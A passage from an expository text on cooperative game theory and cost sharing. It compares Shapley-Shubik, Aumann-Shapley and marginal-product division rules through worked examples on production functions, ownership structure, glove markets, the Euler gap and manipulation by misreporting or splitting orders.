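If this equals the marginal-product share x · fₓ at all quantities, where fₓ is the marginal product of x, then returns must be constant. Each input alone then produces in proportion to its quantity, so f(x, 0) = ax and f(0, y) = by for some constants a and b. Let h be the rest of the output, which the inputs can produce only together:

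f(x, y) = ax + by + h(x, y).

Substituting this into the formula gives the first owner a Shapley-Shubik share of ax + h/2. The marginal-product share is ax + x · hₓ. The two are equal only if

x · hₓ = h/2.

This means that a one percent increase in x raises h by half a percent. The derivative of h/√x with respect to x is then zero, so for a fixed y, h is a constant times √x. The same argument for the second owner shows that h is proportional to √y for a fixed x. Therefore

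f(x, y) = ax + by + c√(xy).

Every function of this form meets the condition, because each owner's marginal-product share equals what their input produces alone plus half of c√(xy). Returns are constant, so the Aumann-Shapley shares are the same. For two inputs, these are therefore the only differentiable production functions for which all three rules agree at all quantities.

For example, if a = b = 1 and c = 2, then 4 units of the first input and 9 of the second produce 4 + 9 + 12 = 25. Alone, the inputs would produce 4 and 9, and each owner gets half of the remaining 12, so the shares are 10 and 15. The marginal products are 2.5 and 5/3, and multiplying them by 4 and 9 units also gives 10 and 15.

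The condition is very restrictive. A firm that produces L^(3/4) · K^(1/4) has constant returns, but suppose each input has one owner and output is 16 units. Division by marginal products gives the owner of labor 12 units and the owner of capital 4, while the Shapley-Shubik rule gives each owner 8. The rule treats them equally because neither input can produce anything alone, even though a one percent increase in labor raises output three times as much as a one percent increase in capital.

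For other functions, the rules can still agree at particular input quantities. If output is xy/(x + y), one unit of each input produces 0.5, and by symmetry all three rules give each owner 0.25. With 1 unit of the first input and 3 of the second, output is 0.75. The Shapley-Shubik rule still divides it equally, while division by marginal products gives about 0.56 to the owner of the scarcer input and 0.19 to the other.

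A similar argument works for more inputs if the rules must also agree when some inputs are absent. Applied to single inputs, then pairs, and so on, it shows that output must be a linear combination of geometric means. With three inputs, the allowed terms are x, y, z, √(xy), √(xz), √(yz) and the cube root of xyz. The inputs that appear in a term all have the same exponent, so marginal products divide the term equally among them, as the Shapley-Shubik rule does.

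### Products of inputs

The Shapley-Shubik and Aumann-Shapley rules agree much more often, because both divide the whole output whatever the returns to scale. Suppose output is x + y + xy, so that 2 units of the first input and 3 of the second produce 11. The first input adds 2 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, an average of 5. The second input adds 3 or 9, an average of 6. These averages are the Shapley-Shubik shares, and the Aumann-Shapley rule gives the same division.

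For the Aumann-Shapley value, the potential is x + y + xy/2. Its derivatives at (2, 3) are 2.5 and 2, and multiplying them by the input quantities 2 and 3 again gives shares of 5 and 6. The marginal-product shares are 8 and 9, because each input receives all of xy in addition to what it produces alone.

This function is multilinear, meaning that each term is a constant times a product of different inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* proves that the Shapley-Shubik rule and the Aumann-Shapley value agree for any multilinear function, even after adding functions of single inputs. We can check this one term at a time because both rules are additive. A product of r inputs is zero if any of them is missing, so the Shapley-Shubik rule divides it equally. Each input's marginal-product share is the whole product. Because the product has degree r, the Aumann-Shapley value divides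 that share by r, which also gives an equal split. Under both rules, a term that depends on only one input goes entirely to that input.

In 1972, the game theorist Guillermo Owen showed how to turn any cooperative game into a multilinear function. Suppose airlines A, B and C take part in the runway independently, with probabilities a, b and c. The expected cost is

6a + 12b + 18c − 6ab − 6ac − 12bc + 6abc.

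The coefficients are the Harsanyi dividends from the runway problem. When all three probabilities equal t, the cost rises with a at the rate 6 − 12t + 6t², which averages 2 as t goes from zero to one. This average is A's Shapley charge, and the same calculation gives 5 for B and 11 for C. Dividing each term of the cost by its degree gives the potential. At a = b = c = 1, the potential is 36 − 12 + 2 = 26, the same value computed earlier from groups of airlines.

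### Which other functions qualify

The square root √(xy) is not multilinear, but the two rules agree for it as well. For two inputs with one owner each, we can find all the differentiable functions for which they agree. Start by giving each input what it would produce alone, which both rules do. The rest is the joint gain

g(x, y) = f(x, y) − f(x, 0) − f(0, y).

The Shapley-Shubik rule splits g equally. If Q is the potential of g, the Aumann-Shapley value gives the two inputs x · Qₓ and y · Qᵧ. These are equal at all quantities only if Q stays the same whenever one input rises and the other falls by the same small percentage. Such changes leave the product xy unchanged, so Q depends only on xy. The joint gain is twice x · Qₓ, so it also depends only on xy. The two rules therefore agree at all quantities exactly when

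f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + w(xy)

for some functions u, v and w. This includes x + y + xy and c√(xy), but not x^(1/3) · y^(2/3).

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* arrives at a smaller family because its rules must divide the change in output from any point to any other, not only from zero. The Aumann-Shapley method then averages marginal products along the straight line between the two points, and the Shapley-Shubik method changes one input at a time and averages over all orders.

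In one of the paper's examples, a firm buys a good from abroad. Its spending is the quantity times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. The final marginal effects would attribute 18 to quantity, 82.5 to price and 30 to the exchange rate, or 130.5 in total. Both Shapley methods attribute about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

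The proof that only multilinear functions and functions of single inputs qualify uses the cross effect, the rate at which more of one input raises the marginal product of another. With two inputs, the starting and final quantities are opposite corners of a rectangle. The Shapley-Shubik method averages the two routes along the edges, while the straight line between the corners divides the rectangle into two triangles. By Green's theorem (a two-dimensional version of the fundamental theorem of calculus), the methods agree only if the cross effects add up to the same amount in both triangles. If this is true in every rectangle, however small, the cross effect must be the same everywhere. Only functions of the form u(x) + v(y) + cxy have a constant cross effect.

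For √(xy), the triangles match when the rectangle has a corner at zero, but not in general. Suppose the first input rises from 1 to 4 while the second falls from 4 to 1. Output is 2 both before and after. The Shapley-Shubik method attributes a gain of 1.5 to the first input and a loss of 1.5 to the second. Under the Aumann-Shapley method, the gain and the loss are each about 1.61.

### Interchangeable goods

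For interchangeable goods, the Aumann-Shapley price is the average cost, but the Shapley-Shubik rule usually gives a different result. Sudhölter (1998), in *Axiomatizations of Game Theoretical Solutions for One-Output Cost Sharing Problems*, finds the cost functions for which the two agree.

Suppose two users demand a total of α units, of which one wants y and the other α − y. The first user adds C(y) to the cost by joining first and C(α) − C(α − y) by joining second. Setting the average of these equal to the user's share at average cost, (y/α) · C(α), gives

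α · [C(y) − C(α − y)] = (2y − α) · C(α).

Sudhölter proves that if this holds for every way of dividing the total α between two users, the rules also agree for any number of users with the same total demand. The nucleolus gives the same charges too.

The quadratic cost C(y) = Ay² + By satisfies the equation. The difference C(y) − C(α − y) is A · [y² − (α − y)²] + B · (2y − α), which simplifies to (2y − α)(Aα + B). Multiplying by α gives (2y − α)(Aα² + Bα), which equals (2y − α)C(α). For example, if C(y) = y² and two users want 1 and 2 units, the total cost is 9. The Shapley-Shubik charges are (1 + 5)/2 = 3 and (4 + 8)/2 = 6, so each user pays the average cost of 3 per unit.

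Many other cost functions satisfy the equation at one particular total α. They only need to have the same gap at y units as at α − y units between the cost curve and the straight line from zero cost at zero units to C(α) at α units. By Sudhölter's theorem, however, the only cost functions that satisfy the equation at every total are those of the form Ay² + By, where A and B are not negative.

For cost functions with continuous second derivatives, the two-input condition gives a short proof. The cross effect of x and y in C(x + y) is C″(x + y), which depends only on their sum. The cross effect in u(x) + v(y) + w(xy) depends only on their product. Positive quantities with the same sum can have different products, so the two cross effects can be equal for all x and y only if they are constant, which makes C quadratic.

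One of Sudhölter's examples has falling marginal costs. Two users want 9 and 16 units, and producing y units costs C(y) = 5√y, so the total cost is 25. Under average cost pricing they pay 9 and 16. Under the Shapley-Shubik rule they pay 10 and 15, since on their own the smaller user would pay 15 and the larger user 20.

Now suppose a cheaper method becomes available for small orders, so any order of up to 25 units costs 1 per unit. The total cost is still 25, but the users could buy their units separately for 9 and 16, and both rules now charge those amounts. Under the Shapley-Shubik rule, the larger user's bill has risen from 15 to 16, even though no order has become more expensive, because the smaller user's separate cost fell by 6 and the larger user's by only 4. A supporter of average cost pricing could argue that this is a reason to ignore the cost of serving each user separately, while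 a supporter of the Shapley-Shubik rule could answer that the smaller user's bargaining position has improved more than the larger user's.

### Kinks

All of these conditions require marginal products to exist. These products do not exist in Pareto's case of fixed proportions, where output is min(x, y), the smaller of the quantities of labor and capital, and the firm has 16 units of each.

Returns are constant, so the potential is still the production function, but that function has no derivatives at this point. If many small owners hold each input, the core does not determine a single division. For any p between 0 and 1, paying p per unit of labor and 1 − p per unit of capital exhausts output. No group could produce more than it receives, because it receives a weighted average of its labor and capital and can produce only the smaller of the two.

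Mertens's extension of the Aumann-Shapley value gives each input 8 by averaging the prices just either side of the kink. Hart points out that both sets of prices are in the core. The core contains every average of its members, so the value is in the core too.

The equal split follows from the shape of the core. According to Neyman, Hart proved in 1977 that if the Shapley values approach the same limit however one divides the players into ever smaller ones, that limit is the core's center of symmetry. The possible prices for labor and capital form a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose center is (0.5, 0.5).

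With labor, capital and land in fixed proportions, the core is a triangle, which has no center of symmetry. The Shapley values then have no single limit. Suppose there are 16 units of each input and each unit of output needs one of each. If we divide all three inputs equally finely, each is the scarcest input in a random group a third of the time and receives about 5.33. If the pieces of labor are 100 times as large as the others but still tiny, the amount of labor in the group varies about ten times as much. Labor is then the scarcest input about 48 percent of the time and receives 7.6, while capital and land receive 4.2 each.

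Mertens's extension avoids this dependence by using the Cauchy distribution. Neyman notes that when the core has finitely many dimensions, the extended value is a weighted average of its extreme points, which here are the corners of the triangle. By symmetry, the weights are equal, so each input receives 5.33.

Like the extended Aumann-Shapley value, the Shapley-Shubik rule divides the output of labor and capital equally at the kink. It also divides output equally away from the kink, where only the other two rules agree. With 17 units of capital, for example, it still gives each owner 8 of the 16 units of output, since neither can produce anything alone, while the other two rules give all 16 to labor.

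### What the axioms imply for narrower classes

Axioms that single out one rule for all cost functions may allow more than one rule for a particular kind of function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* cites a 1996 observation by Redekop that when marginal costs are increasing, the Aumann-Shapley method satisfies all the axioms that otherwise single out the Shapley-Shubik rule. Someone who knows in advance that marginal costs are increasing could therefore accept those axioms and still use either method.

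Constant returns raise a similar problem. The proof of Samet and Tauman's theorems uses functions such as (2x + 3y)², which has increasing returns if it describes output and decreasing returns if it describes cost. A regulator who deals only with constant returns could reasonably ask why a price should depend on what the axioms require for such functions.

Mirman and Neyman (1983), in *Prices for Homogeneous Cost Functions*, addressed this objection for convex, nondecreasing cost functions that are homogeneous of degree one. They showed that only one continuous price rule satisfies axioms similar to those in the earlier theorems. Haimanko (2002), in *Marginal cost price rule for homogeneous cost functions*, proved that only marginal-cost prices satisfy standard versions of exhaustion, additivity, rescaling, consistency and monotonicity for continuously differentiable homogeneous cost functions,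 convex or not. "Homogeneous" must mean degree one here, since otherwise these prices would not recover the cost.

The Shapley-Shubik rule must therefore break one of these axioms even under constant returns, and it breaks consistency. Suppose 4 units of labor and 4 of capital produce √(4 · 4) = 4. With one player for each input, labor and capital receive 2 each. Now suppose the labor consists of two interchangeable kinds, with 2 units of each, and each kind is a separate player. Capital's share rises to about 2.28, although production has not changed and division by marginal products still gives capital 2.

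The table lists the conditions for agreement. Except in the last row, they apply to differentiable functions with zero output or cost at zero quantities, and the Shapley-Shubik rule treats each input or demand as a single player.

| Rules | Condition for agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal-product and Aumann-Shapley | Constant returns | x^(1/3) · y^(2/3) at (27, 8): 4 and 8 |
| Marginal-product and Aumann-Shapley, in proportion only | Homothetic, for increasing functions | L^(3/4) · K^(1/2) at (16, 16): 24 and 16 against 19.2 and 12.8 |
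| Shapley-Shubik and Aumann-Shapley, two inputs | u(x) + v(y) + w(xy) | x + y + xy at (2, 3): 5 and 6 |
| Shapley-Shubik and Aumann-Shapley, for changes between any two points | Multilinear, plus functions of single inputs | Quantity × price × exchange rate |
| Shapley-Shubik and Aumann-Shapley, interchangeable goods | Ay² + By, where y is the total quantity | y² with demands of 1 and 2: 3 and 6 |
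| All three, two inputs | ax + by + c√(xy) | x + y + 2√(xy) at (4, 9): 10 and 15 |
| Shapley-Shubik and extended Aumann-Shapley, min(x, y) | Equal quantities | 16 units of each: 8 and 8 |

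## Whether the claimants are owners or units

A firm that produces L^(3/4) · K^(1/4) makes 16 units of output from 16 units of labor and 16 of capital. Paying each input its marginal product gives labor 12 units of the output. Under the Shapley value, labor receives between 6.86 and 12.8 units in the cases below, which differ only in how many people own each input.

### One owner or many

Suppose one person owns all the capital and a very large number of workers each supply a little labor. In a random order, the owner is equally likely to arrive at any point. If a fraction t of the workers has already come, the owner's arrival raises output from nothing to 16 · t^(3/4). The average over all values of t is

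16 · ∫₀¹ t^(3/4) dt = 16 · 4/7 ≈ 9.14,

which leaves 6.86 for the workers, or 42.9 percent. The result does not need an enormous workforce. With two workers the owner gets 8.50, and with ten the owner gets 9.01.

If a union controls all the labor and many people each own a little capital, the union arrives at a random point, when a fraction t of the capital is present. It adds 16 · t^(1/4), which averages 16 · 4/5 = 12.8, or 80 percent of output. If both inputs have many owners, about the same fraction of each is present at any time. With constant returns to scale, the marginal products are then the same as at full scale, so labor receives 12.

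The table adds the range of amounts that labor can receive in the core.

| Owners of labor | Owners of capital | Labor's Shapley share | Labor's range in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| One union | One | 8 (50%) | 0 to 16 |
| Very many | One | 6.86 (42.9%) | 0 to 12 |
| One union | Very many | 12.8 (80%) | 12 to 16 |
| Very many | Very many | 12 (75%) | 12 |

The figure in the second row is low because a worker who arrives before the single owner of the capital adds nothing. A worker who arrives at time t finds the owner there with probability t, and then has all of the capital to work with and adds 0.75 · t^(−1/4) per unit of labor. The expected contribution is therefore t · 0.75 · t^(−1/4), which averages about 0.43 over all arrival times. When many people own the capital, a worker who arrives at time t finds a fraction t of it for certain and adds 0.75 per unit of labor. The marginal product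 of capital falls as more of it is used, so having half of the capital for certain adds more to expected output than an even chance of having all of it.

Each side gains by acting as one party, whether or not the other side does the same. Workers who form a union raise their share from 6.86 to 8 against a single owner, and from 12 to 12.8 against many. Owners of capital who combine raise theirs from 3.2 to 8 against a union, and from 4 to 9.14 against separate workers. But if both sides organize this way, labor gets 8 instead of the 12 it gets when neither does.

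Merging can also reduce the claimants' combined share. If three people are all indispensable to a project worth 90, each has a Shapley value of 30. If two of them merged, they would get 45 between them instead of 60. Workers gain by merging because they can replace one another, which lets an employer use each one as an alternative to the others when they bargain separately. People who need one another already have bargaining power separately, and they give up part of it by becoming a single player.

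Most real cases lie between one owner of each input and very many. Suppose two people each own half the labor and two others each own half the capital. One owner of each kind can together produce 8. One owner of labor with both owners of capital can produce 9.51, and both owners of labor with one owner of capital can produce 13.45. An owner of labor adds nothing when joining first, and on average adds 5.33 when joining second, 6.81 when third and 6.49 when last. These four figures average 4.66, so the two owners of labor together receive 9.31, or 58.2 percent of total output. Labor's share rises slowly toward 75 percent as the number of owners grows, reaching 62.3 percent with three equal owners on each side and 64.7 percent with four.

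The Shapley value also falls outside the core in the two-by-two case. It gives both owners of labor and one owner of capital 12.66 together, although they could produce 13.45 without the other owner of capital. Divisions in the core give the two owners of labor a total of between 10.91 and 12.97. The Shapley value differs from marginal-product shares in this case by more than the owners' power to leave would justify.

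### Land and labor

Shapley and Shubik studied the effect of ownership in "Ownership and the Production Function" (1967), and Shapley retold two of its models the same year. In the landlord and peasants story, the landlord is equally likely to take any position in the order of arrival, so the landlord's value is the average of the crops that each number of peasants, from zero to all of them, could raise. With many peasants, the landlord's share of the crop is the fraction of the enclosing rectangle that lies under the production curve, and the peasants get the fraction above it.

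The other model divides the cornfield among small farmers, who own different amounts of land and can supply different amounts of labor. A group that owns a quarter of the land produces a quarter of what its workers could raise on the whole field. If each farmer is small compared with the village, then a farmer's approximate value is

[A · (share of the land) + (1 − A) · (share of the labor)] · (total crop),

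where A is the fraction of the rectangle under the curve. If A is close to one, a few workers can raise nearly the whole crop, so extra labor adds little and a farmer's claim rests mainly on land. If A is close to zero, labor is the critical input.

Shapley noticed that this formula gives the earlier answer when one player owns all the land, even though so large a player might have been expected to make the approximation inaccurate. This happens because output in this model is proportional to land. Workers produce the same output on average with half the land for certain as with an even chance of all of it, so the number of landowners doesn't affect the workers' share. If the crop grows with labor to the power 3/4, A is 4/7, and labor's share is 42.9 percent whether there is one landlord or a thousand.

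Breaking up a large estate would therefore not raise labor's Shapley share on this farm, but breaking up the ownership of capital raises it from 42.9 to 75 percent in the Cobb-Douglas firm. The two technologies respond to labor in the same way but differ in their returns to scale, and small groups can do without a large owner only if small-scale production is efficient. Half the land with half the workers produces only about 30 percent of the crop, while half the capital with half the labor produces half the firm's output.

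*The proportional Shapley value and an application* (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2016) proposes a different division for farmers who each supply one worker. The rule splits each coalition's Harsanyi dividend in proportion to what its members could produce alone. The paper proves that, in this model, the rule divides the whole crop in proportion to landholdings. Suppose two farmers own a quarter and three quarters of a field on which one worker could raise 60 and two could raise 100. Alone on their own land, they would produce 15 and 45. The ordinary Shapley value splits the remaining 40 equally, for shares of 35 and 65, while the proportional rule gives 25 and 75.

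Béal and colleagues point out that the weights, unlike fixed weights, adjust automatically when one farmer buys land from another. But the shares still depend on who counts as one farmer. Suppose three farmers own equal plots, and the whole field yields 60, 100 or 120 with one, two or three workers. Each farmer receives 40. If two of them register as a single farm with two workers, that farm could produce 66.7 alone and the other farmer 20, so the pair's share rises from 80 to about 92.

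### Bargaining inside the firm

In *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts*, Stole and Zwiebel (1996) derived a result closely related to the Shapley wage from wage bargaining, even though no firm hires its owner and workers in random order. In their model, contracts cannot commit the firm or its employees to wages and employment, so anyone can reopen the terms. They looked for outcomes that no party would want to renegotiate.

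The simplest version has one firm and identical workers who would earn nothing elsewhere. Let π(m) be the firm's profit with m workers and w(m) the wage. If a worker quits, the firm renegotiates with the others and its profit falls to π(m − 1). Suppose the firm and the worker split equally what they gain by staying together. Then

w(m) = π(m) − π(m − 1).

Profit and wages also use up the whole output f(m), so π(m) + m · w(m) = f(m). Combining the two equations gives

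π(m) = [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(m)] / (m + 1).

This equals the landlord's Shapley value because the wage equation makes the firm and the worker lose equal amounts if they part, which is Myerson's condition for the value. With very many workers and a fixed stock of capital, the same calculation in the Cobb-Douglas case gives the firm 57.1 percent of the output and the workers 42.9 percent.

Stole and Zwiebel also describe the firm's profit as a weighted average of the profits of a neoclassical firm, which does not bargain. Suppose each peasant could earn 10 elsewhere, and the crop is worth 95 with one peasant and 100 with two. A landlord who paid the outside wage would make 0 with no peasants, 85 with one and 80 with two. A landlord who bargains with two peasants makes the average of these three profits, which is 55. With only one peasant, the bargaining landlord would make the average of 0 and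 85, which is 42.5.

So the bargaining landlord hires the second peasant, who adds only 5 to the crop but could have earned 10 elsewhere. A landlord who could fix wages in advance would hire only one. The second peasant is worth hiring because the first then becomes easier to replace, which lowers the wage from 52.5 to 22.5. The number of separate workers here affects both the size of the output and how it is divided.

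All of this holds only if the firm can't easily replace its workers from outside. If equally good substitutes are available, a worker who threatens to quit can't bargain for more than the outside wage.

The division also depends on the bargaining procedure. *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values* (Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio, 2019) re-solves the game that Stole and Zwiebel proposed. In its only subgame perfect equilibrium (one in which every party's strategy is also the best choice at each later stage), workers who bargain earlier gain more than those who bargain later, and more than the firm. These payoffs are not the Shapley values, and the paper proposes another game that does lead to them. The equal-loss equations above remain correct as algebra, but a firm that bargains with its workers in a fixed sequence has no obvious reason to satisfy them. The Shapley wage is therefore a sensible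 prediction only where workers gain no advantage from bargaining early.

### The glove market as it grows

In the market with one left glove and two right gloves, a pair sells for $1. Without the left-glove holder there would be no pair, so their marginal contribution to the market is $1. Either right-glove holder could leave without any loss, so each has a marginal contribution of zero. The contributions add up to exactly the $1 available, which is unusual for a finite game, so the dollar can be divided by marginal contributions without any averaging.

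The Shapley value nevertheless gives the left-glove holder 2/3 and each right-glove holder 1/6. The left-glove holder completes a pair in every order except the third in which they come first. A right-glove holder completes a pair only when they come second, right after the left-glove holder, which happens in one order out of six. The Shapley value counts these early contributions even though right gloves are plentiful in the complete market.

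Shapley calculated what happens when the market is copied, keeping twice as many right gloves as left ones. The last row extends his calculations with the same formula.

| Left gloves | Right gloves | Value of each left glove | Value of each right glove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $0.667 | $0.167 |
| 2 | 4 | $0.733 | $0.133 |
| 3 | 6 | $0.774 | $0.113 |
| 4 | 8 | $0.802 | $0.099 |
| 100 | 200 | about $0.98 | about $0.01 |

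The values approach the marginal contributions, 1 and 0. A right glove adds value only if it arrives while left gloves outnumber right ones. That often happens among the first few arrivals but almost never later, when there are about two right gloves for every left one. As the market grows, the right-glove holders' total approaches only $2, shared among more and more people.

Convergence is much slower when the two sides are nearly equal. With 7 left gloves and 8 right ones, competition would drive the price of a right glove to zero, but the Shapley value is still 34 cents for each right glove and 61 cents for each left glove. Shapley defended the difference with an example of collusion. At a price of zero, the right-glove holders could agree that two of them will leave the market, which would make right gloves scarcer than left ones. One fewer pair would be sold, but the threat is credible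 enough that it might raise the price of right gloves. A large surplus is harder to remove in this way, and the Shapley value of each surplus-side glove is then small.

With equal numbers of left and right gloves, the Shapley value gives each glove 50 cents, however large the market is. Copying the market therefore does not bring the value any closer to each glove's marginal contribution, which is $1.

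### Value equivalence

The glove market is an example of the value equivalence theorem. As Hart states it, the value gives the same divisions as competitive prices in a sufficiently differentiable and perfectly competitive market. This is because, under constant returns, the value and the core both give each small trader their marginal product.

Shapley (1964) proved the theorem for a sequence of finite markets with more and more traders, and Aumann and Shapley (1974) proved it for a continuum of traders. Both assumed that traders can transfer satisfaction among themselves at a fixed rate, as they can if money is worth the same to all of them.

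Without that assumption, nobody can add up what a group's members gain. Shapley's 1969 solution gives each person a weight that converts their satisfaction into a common unit, then computes the value as if transfers in that unit were possible. A division counts as a value if the traders can reach it without such transfers. Aumann (1975) proved equivalence for this value with a continuum of traders, and Mas-Colell (1977) did so for growing finite markets.

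Full equivalence requires differentiability. Champsaur (1975) and Hart (1977) showed that without it, every value division is still in the core, but the core may contain many others. For example, with equal numbers of left and right gloves, every split of the dollar is competitive. The same is true of labor and capital in fixed proportions.

Equivalence can fail for the solution that John Harsanyi proposed for games without transferable satisfaction. For some set of weights, a Harsanyi value must both maximize people's weighted total satisfaction and meet an equal-treatment condition. Hart and Mas-Colell expressed this condition through a potential, whose slopes must be payoffs that each possible population could just achieve. When satisfaction is transferable, this gives a linear equation and the Aumann-Shapley value. Otherwise the equation is usually nonlinear and may have no smooth solution.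 If the potential is smooth at the actual population, the resulting division is still in the core. But Hart and Mas-Colell also found a market in which the core contains exactly one division and the Harsanyi value is a different one. So among people who favor a fair-division rule, the theorem supports competitive prices only for those who accept Shapley's way of comparing satisfaction.

The theorem also requires every trader to be small, so that the market has no "atoms". *The Continuum Economy* explains that "atom" keeps its Greek meaning of something indivisible, so a union that bargains for all workers is an atom, however many members it has. So is the single owner of capital, who keeps labor's value at 42.9 percent regardless of the number of workers.

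### The marginal product of a person

In the usual theory, a marginal product belongs to a unit of labor or capital. Joseph Ostroy's work, including *A Reformulation of the Marginal Productivity Theory of Distribution* (1984), assigns marginal products to people instead. A person's marginal product is what everyone together would lose if that person left with all their goods and skills. On this view, perfect competition exists when each person can receive that whole amount. Makowski and Ostroy call this full appropriation and use it in place of the usual assumption that people take prices as given.

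In *Positively Homogeneous Saddle-Functions and Euler's Theorem in Games*, Ostroy and Song (2025) measure how far a market is from this condition. They imagine k copies of every person in a game and record how much the total falls when one person of each kind leaves, one at a time. The Euler gap is the sum of these losses minus the total that a single copy of the game would produce. If the gap is zero, everyone can receive their full marginal product and the payments exhaust the total.

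The gap is never negative in their setting, because they assume that a group can use its own resources without outside interference and can divide into whatever smaller groups do best. Without this assumption, the gap can be negative. For example, when any two of three voters can take a prize of 1, the group loses nothing if one voter leaves, so the marginal products add up to 0, which is less than the prize.

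In this example, Ann owns two left gloves and Bob owns three right gloves. The table shows how the gap closes as the number of copies of the market grows.

| Copies of each person | Pairs | Loss without one Ann | Loss without one Bob | Euler gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With one copy, both people are indispensable. With three copies, one Bob can leave without any loss because there are enough spare right gloves, and the gap stays at zero in every larger market.

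Ostroy and Song prove that this pattern is general when people have finitely many possible actions. The maximum total, as a function of the population, is then made up of flat pieces that meet at edges. If the actual population lies inside one of these pieces, some finite number of copies closes the gap completely. If it lies on an edge, the gap stays above a fixed positive amount however many copies there are. For example, if Ann and Bob own one glove each, each departure means one fewer pair. The losses add up to 2 and a single copy makes only 1 pair, so the gap is 1 however many copies there are.

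Having many traders therefore isn't enough to make a market competitive in Ostroy's sense. Ostroy and Song complain that research on markets with a continuum of traders has stressed the number of traders more than the constant returns that come from copying them.

For smooth production, the gap shrinks gradually but never quite reaches zero. If k people each own a unit of labor and k others each own a unit of capital, the gap for the Cobb-Douglas function is 1 when k is 1, about 0.13 when k is 2 and about 0.01 when k is 16. Marginal products approach their competitive levels faster than Shapley values do. With four owners on each side, an owner of labor has a marginal product of about 0.78 and a Shapley value of 0.65, compared with a competitive level of 0.75. The marginal product depends only on how much output falls when one owner leaves the full group, while the Shapley value also averages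 over the owner's contributions to small and lopsided groups.

That difference creates a problem for Ostroy and Song's Proposition 10, which states that the Shapley value of the game coincides with the payments in Euler's theorem if the maximum total is differentiable at the actual population. In the market with one left glove and two right ones, the number of pairs is the smaller of the two quantities. Near this population, it rises by 1 for each left glove and by 0 for each right glove. It is therefore differentiable there, the Euler gap is zero, and the Euler payments are 1, 0 and 0. But the Shapley value is 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

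So the proposition as worded is false for the ordinary Shapley value of a finite game. Differentiability at the actual population restricts only what happens in similar populations, but two of the three traders can form a group with equal numbers of left and right gloves, which is at the kink. The proposition does hold for the value of the endlessly copied market, where such groups have almost no weight. Ostroy and Song probably meant this version, since they relate their reading of the Shapley value to Aumann and Shapley's results for games with finitely many types of player. The correction does not affect their theorems on the Euler gap.

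### Telling the truth about preferences

If shares depend on how much each person reports gaining, someone may profit by understating their gain. Ostroy and Song prove that people who receive their full marginal products cannot profit this way.

A person's marginal product is the total gain with them minus the total gain without them. What they report does not affect the second amount, so someone paid their marginal product can raise the payment only by raising the true total. An honest report already leads the group to the arrangement that maximizes that total. Economists use the same idea in Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms, which charge people for the losses their presence causes others.

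Suppose a buyer values a painting at 10 and its owner values it at 4. The sale creates a gain of 6. Both people are needed for the sale, so each has a marginal product of 6, and together these exceed the gain by 6. If they agree to trade at the midpoint of their stated values and both tell the truth, the price is 7 and the buyer gains 3. If the buyer claims to value the painting at only 6, the price falls to 5 and the buyer gains 5. Paying both people their marginal products would remove the incentive to lie, but someone else would have to supply the additional 6.

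If a second seller has an identical painting, either seller can leave without reducing the joint gain, so the buyer's marginal product is 6 and each seller's is 0. The gap is zero, the price is 4, and nobody can gain by misreporting a value. The Shapley value does worse in this market, which has the same structure as the one with three gloves. It gives the buyer 4 and each seller 1, so the buyer pays 6 in all. A buyer who claims a value of 7 instead of 10 reduces the apparent gain from 6 to 3, pays only 5 and actually gains 5 instead of 4.

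Ostroy and Song also prove that when the gap is positive, someone can profit from a false report. In a very large market without kinks, no individual can profit this way. These results cover only people acting alone, so the two sellers could still agree that one will withdraw, as the holders of surplus right gloves might, and then bargain with the buyer over the whole 6.

### Merging and splitting demands

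Buyers who share a cost can order under several names or combine their orders under one, which may be an easier way to manipulate their bills than misstating their preferences. Whether this helps them depends on whether the rule divides the cost among buyers or among units.

Suppose a delivery firm has free space for one more parcel. A second parcel requires an extra van costing 9, and a third fits in the same van at no extra cost, so one, two and three parcels cost 0, 9 and 9. One customer sends two parcels and another sends one. Under the Shapley-Shubik rule, the larger customer adds 9 to the cost whether counted first or second, and so pays the whole 9, while the smaller customer pays nothing. If the larger customer sends the two parcels under separate names, there appear to be three identical customers, who are charged 3 each, so the larger customer pays 6 instead of 9 and the smaller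 customer pays 3 instead of nothing.

With other costs, two customers save by merging. If one, two and three parcels cost 6, 8 and 9, three separate customers again pay 3 each. Two who order together pay a total of (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5 instead of 6, and the third customer's bill rises to 3.5.

The unit-by-unit version of the Aumann-Shapley rule charges 3 per parcel in all of these cases, because its players are the parcels. The theorem in *Aumann-Shapley Pricing* that singles out this rule also assumes that splitting an order never changes the bill. We can therefore split every order into single units and treat each unit as a buyer, which gives an ordinary cooperative game. Renaming a buyer is a trivial split, so it can't change the bill either, and the rule must charge the same for interchangeable units. Together with the theorem's other conditions, this leads to the Shapley value of the game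 among units.

The result is a strong argument for counting units when the seller can't tell who is behind an order, but a weaker argument about wages. A union's members can withdraw their labor together, so the union is not a false name. Counting hours instead of organizations would give labor 75 percent in the Cobb-Douglas firm whether or not the workers had organized. That share is an attractive measure of labor's contribution to production, but it is a poor prediction of a settlement with a union, and counting hours takes away the members' reward for organizing.

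Ownership can matter for costs too, if a participant brings something besides a demand. Bahel and Trudeau (2013), in *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation*, give the example of a gas pipeline that crosses a country that demands no gas. Without the country's permission, some buyers would have to use more expensive transport. A rule that counted only units of gas would not account for this contribution.

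In this broader setting, infinitely many rules are safe against merging and splitting, and they differ in how much they reward cooperation. Bahel and Trudeau's public Aumann-Shapley rule never rewards it, so the transit country would receive nothing. When the cost is a function of total demand multiplied by a function of the number of participants, their private version gives the largest reward of any rule in the family they study.

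They also strengthen the requirement so that nobody's bill may change when a buyer splits an order. A rule that leaves only the splitting buyer's bill unchanged can still be manipulated. In one of their examples, a buyer who splits an order pays 4 as before, but another buyer's bill falls from 2 to 1. The second buyer would be willing to pay the first up to 1 for splitting.

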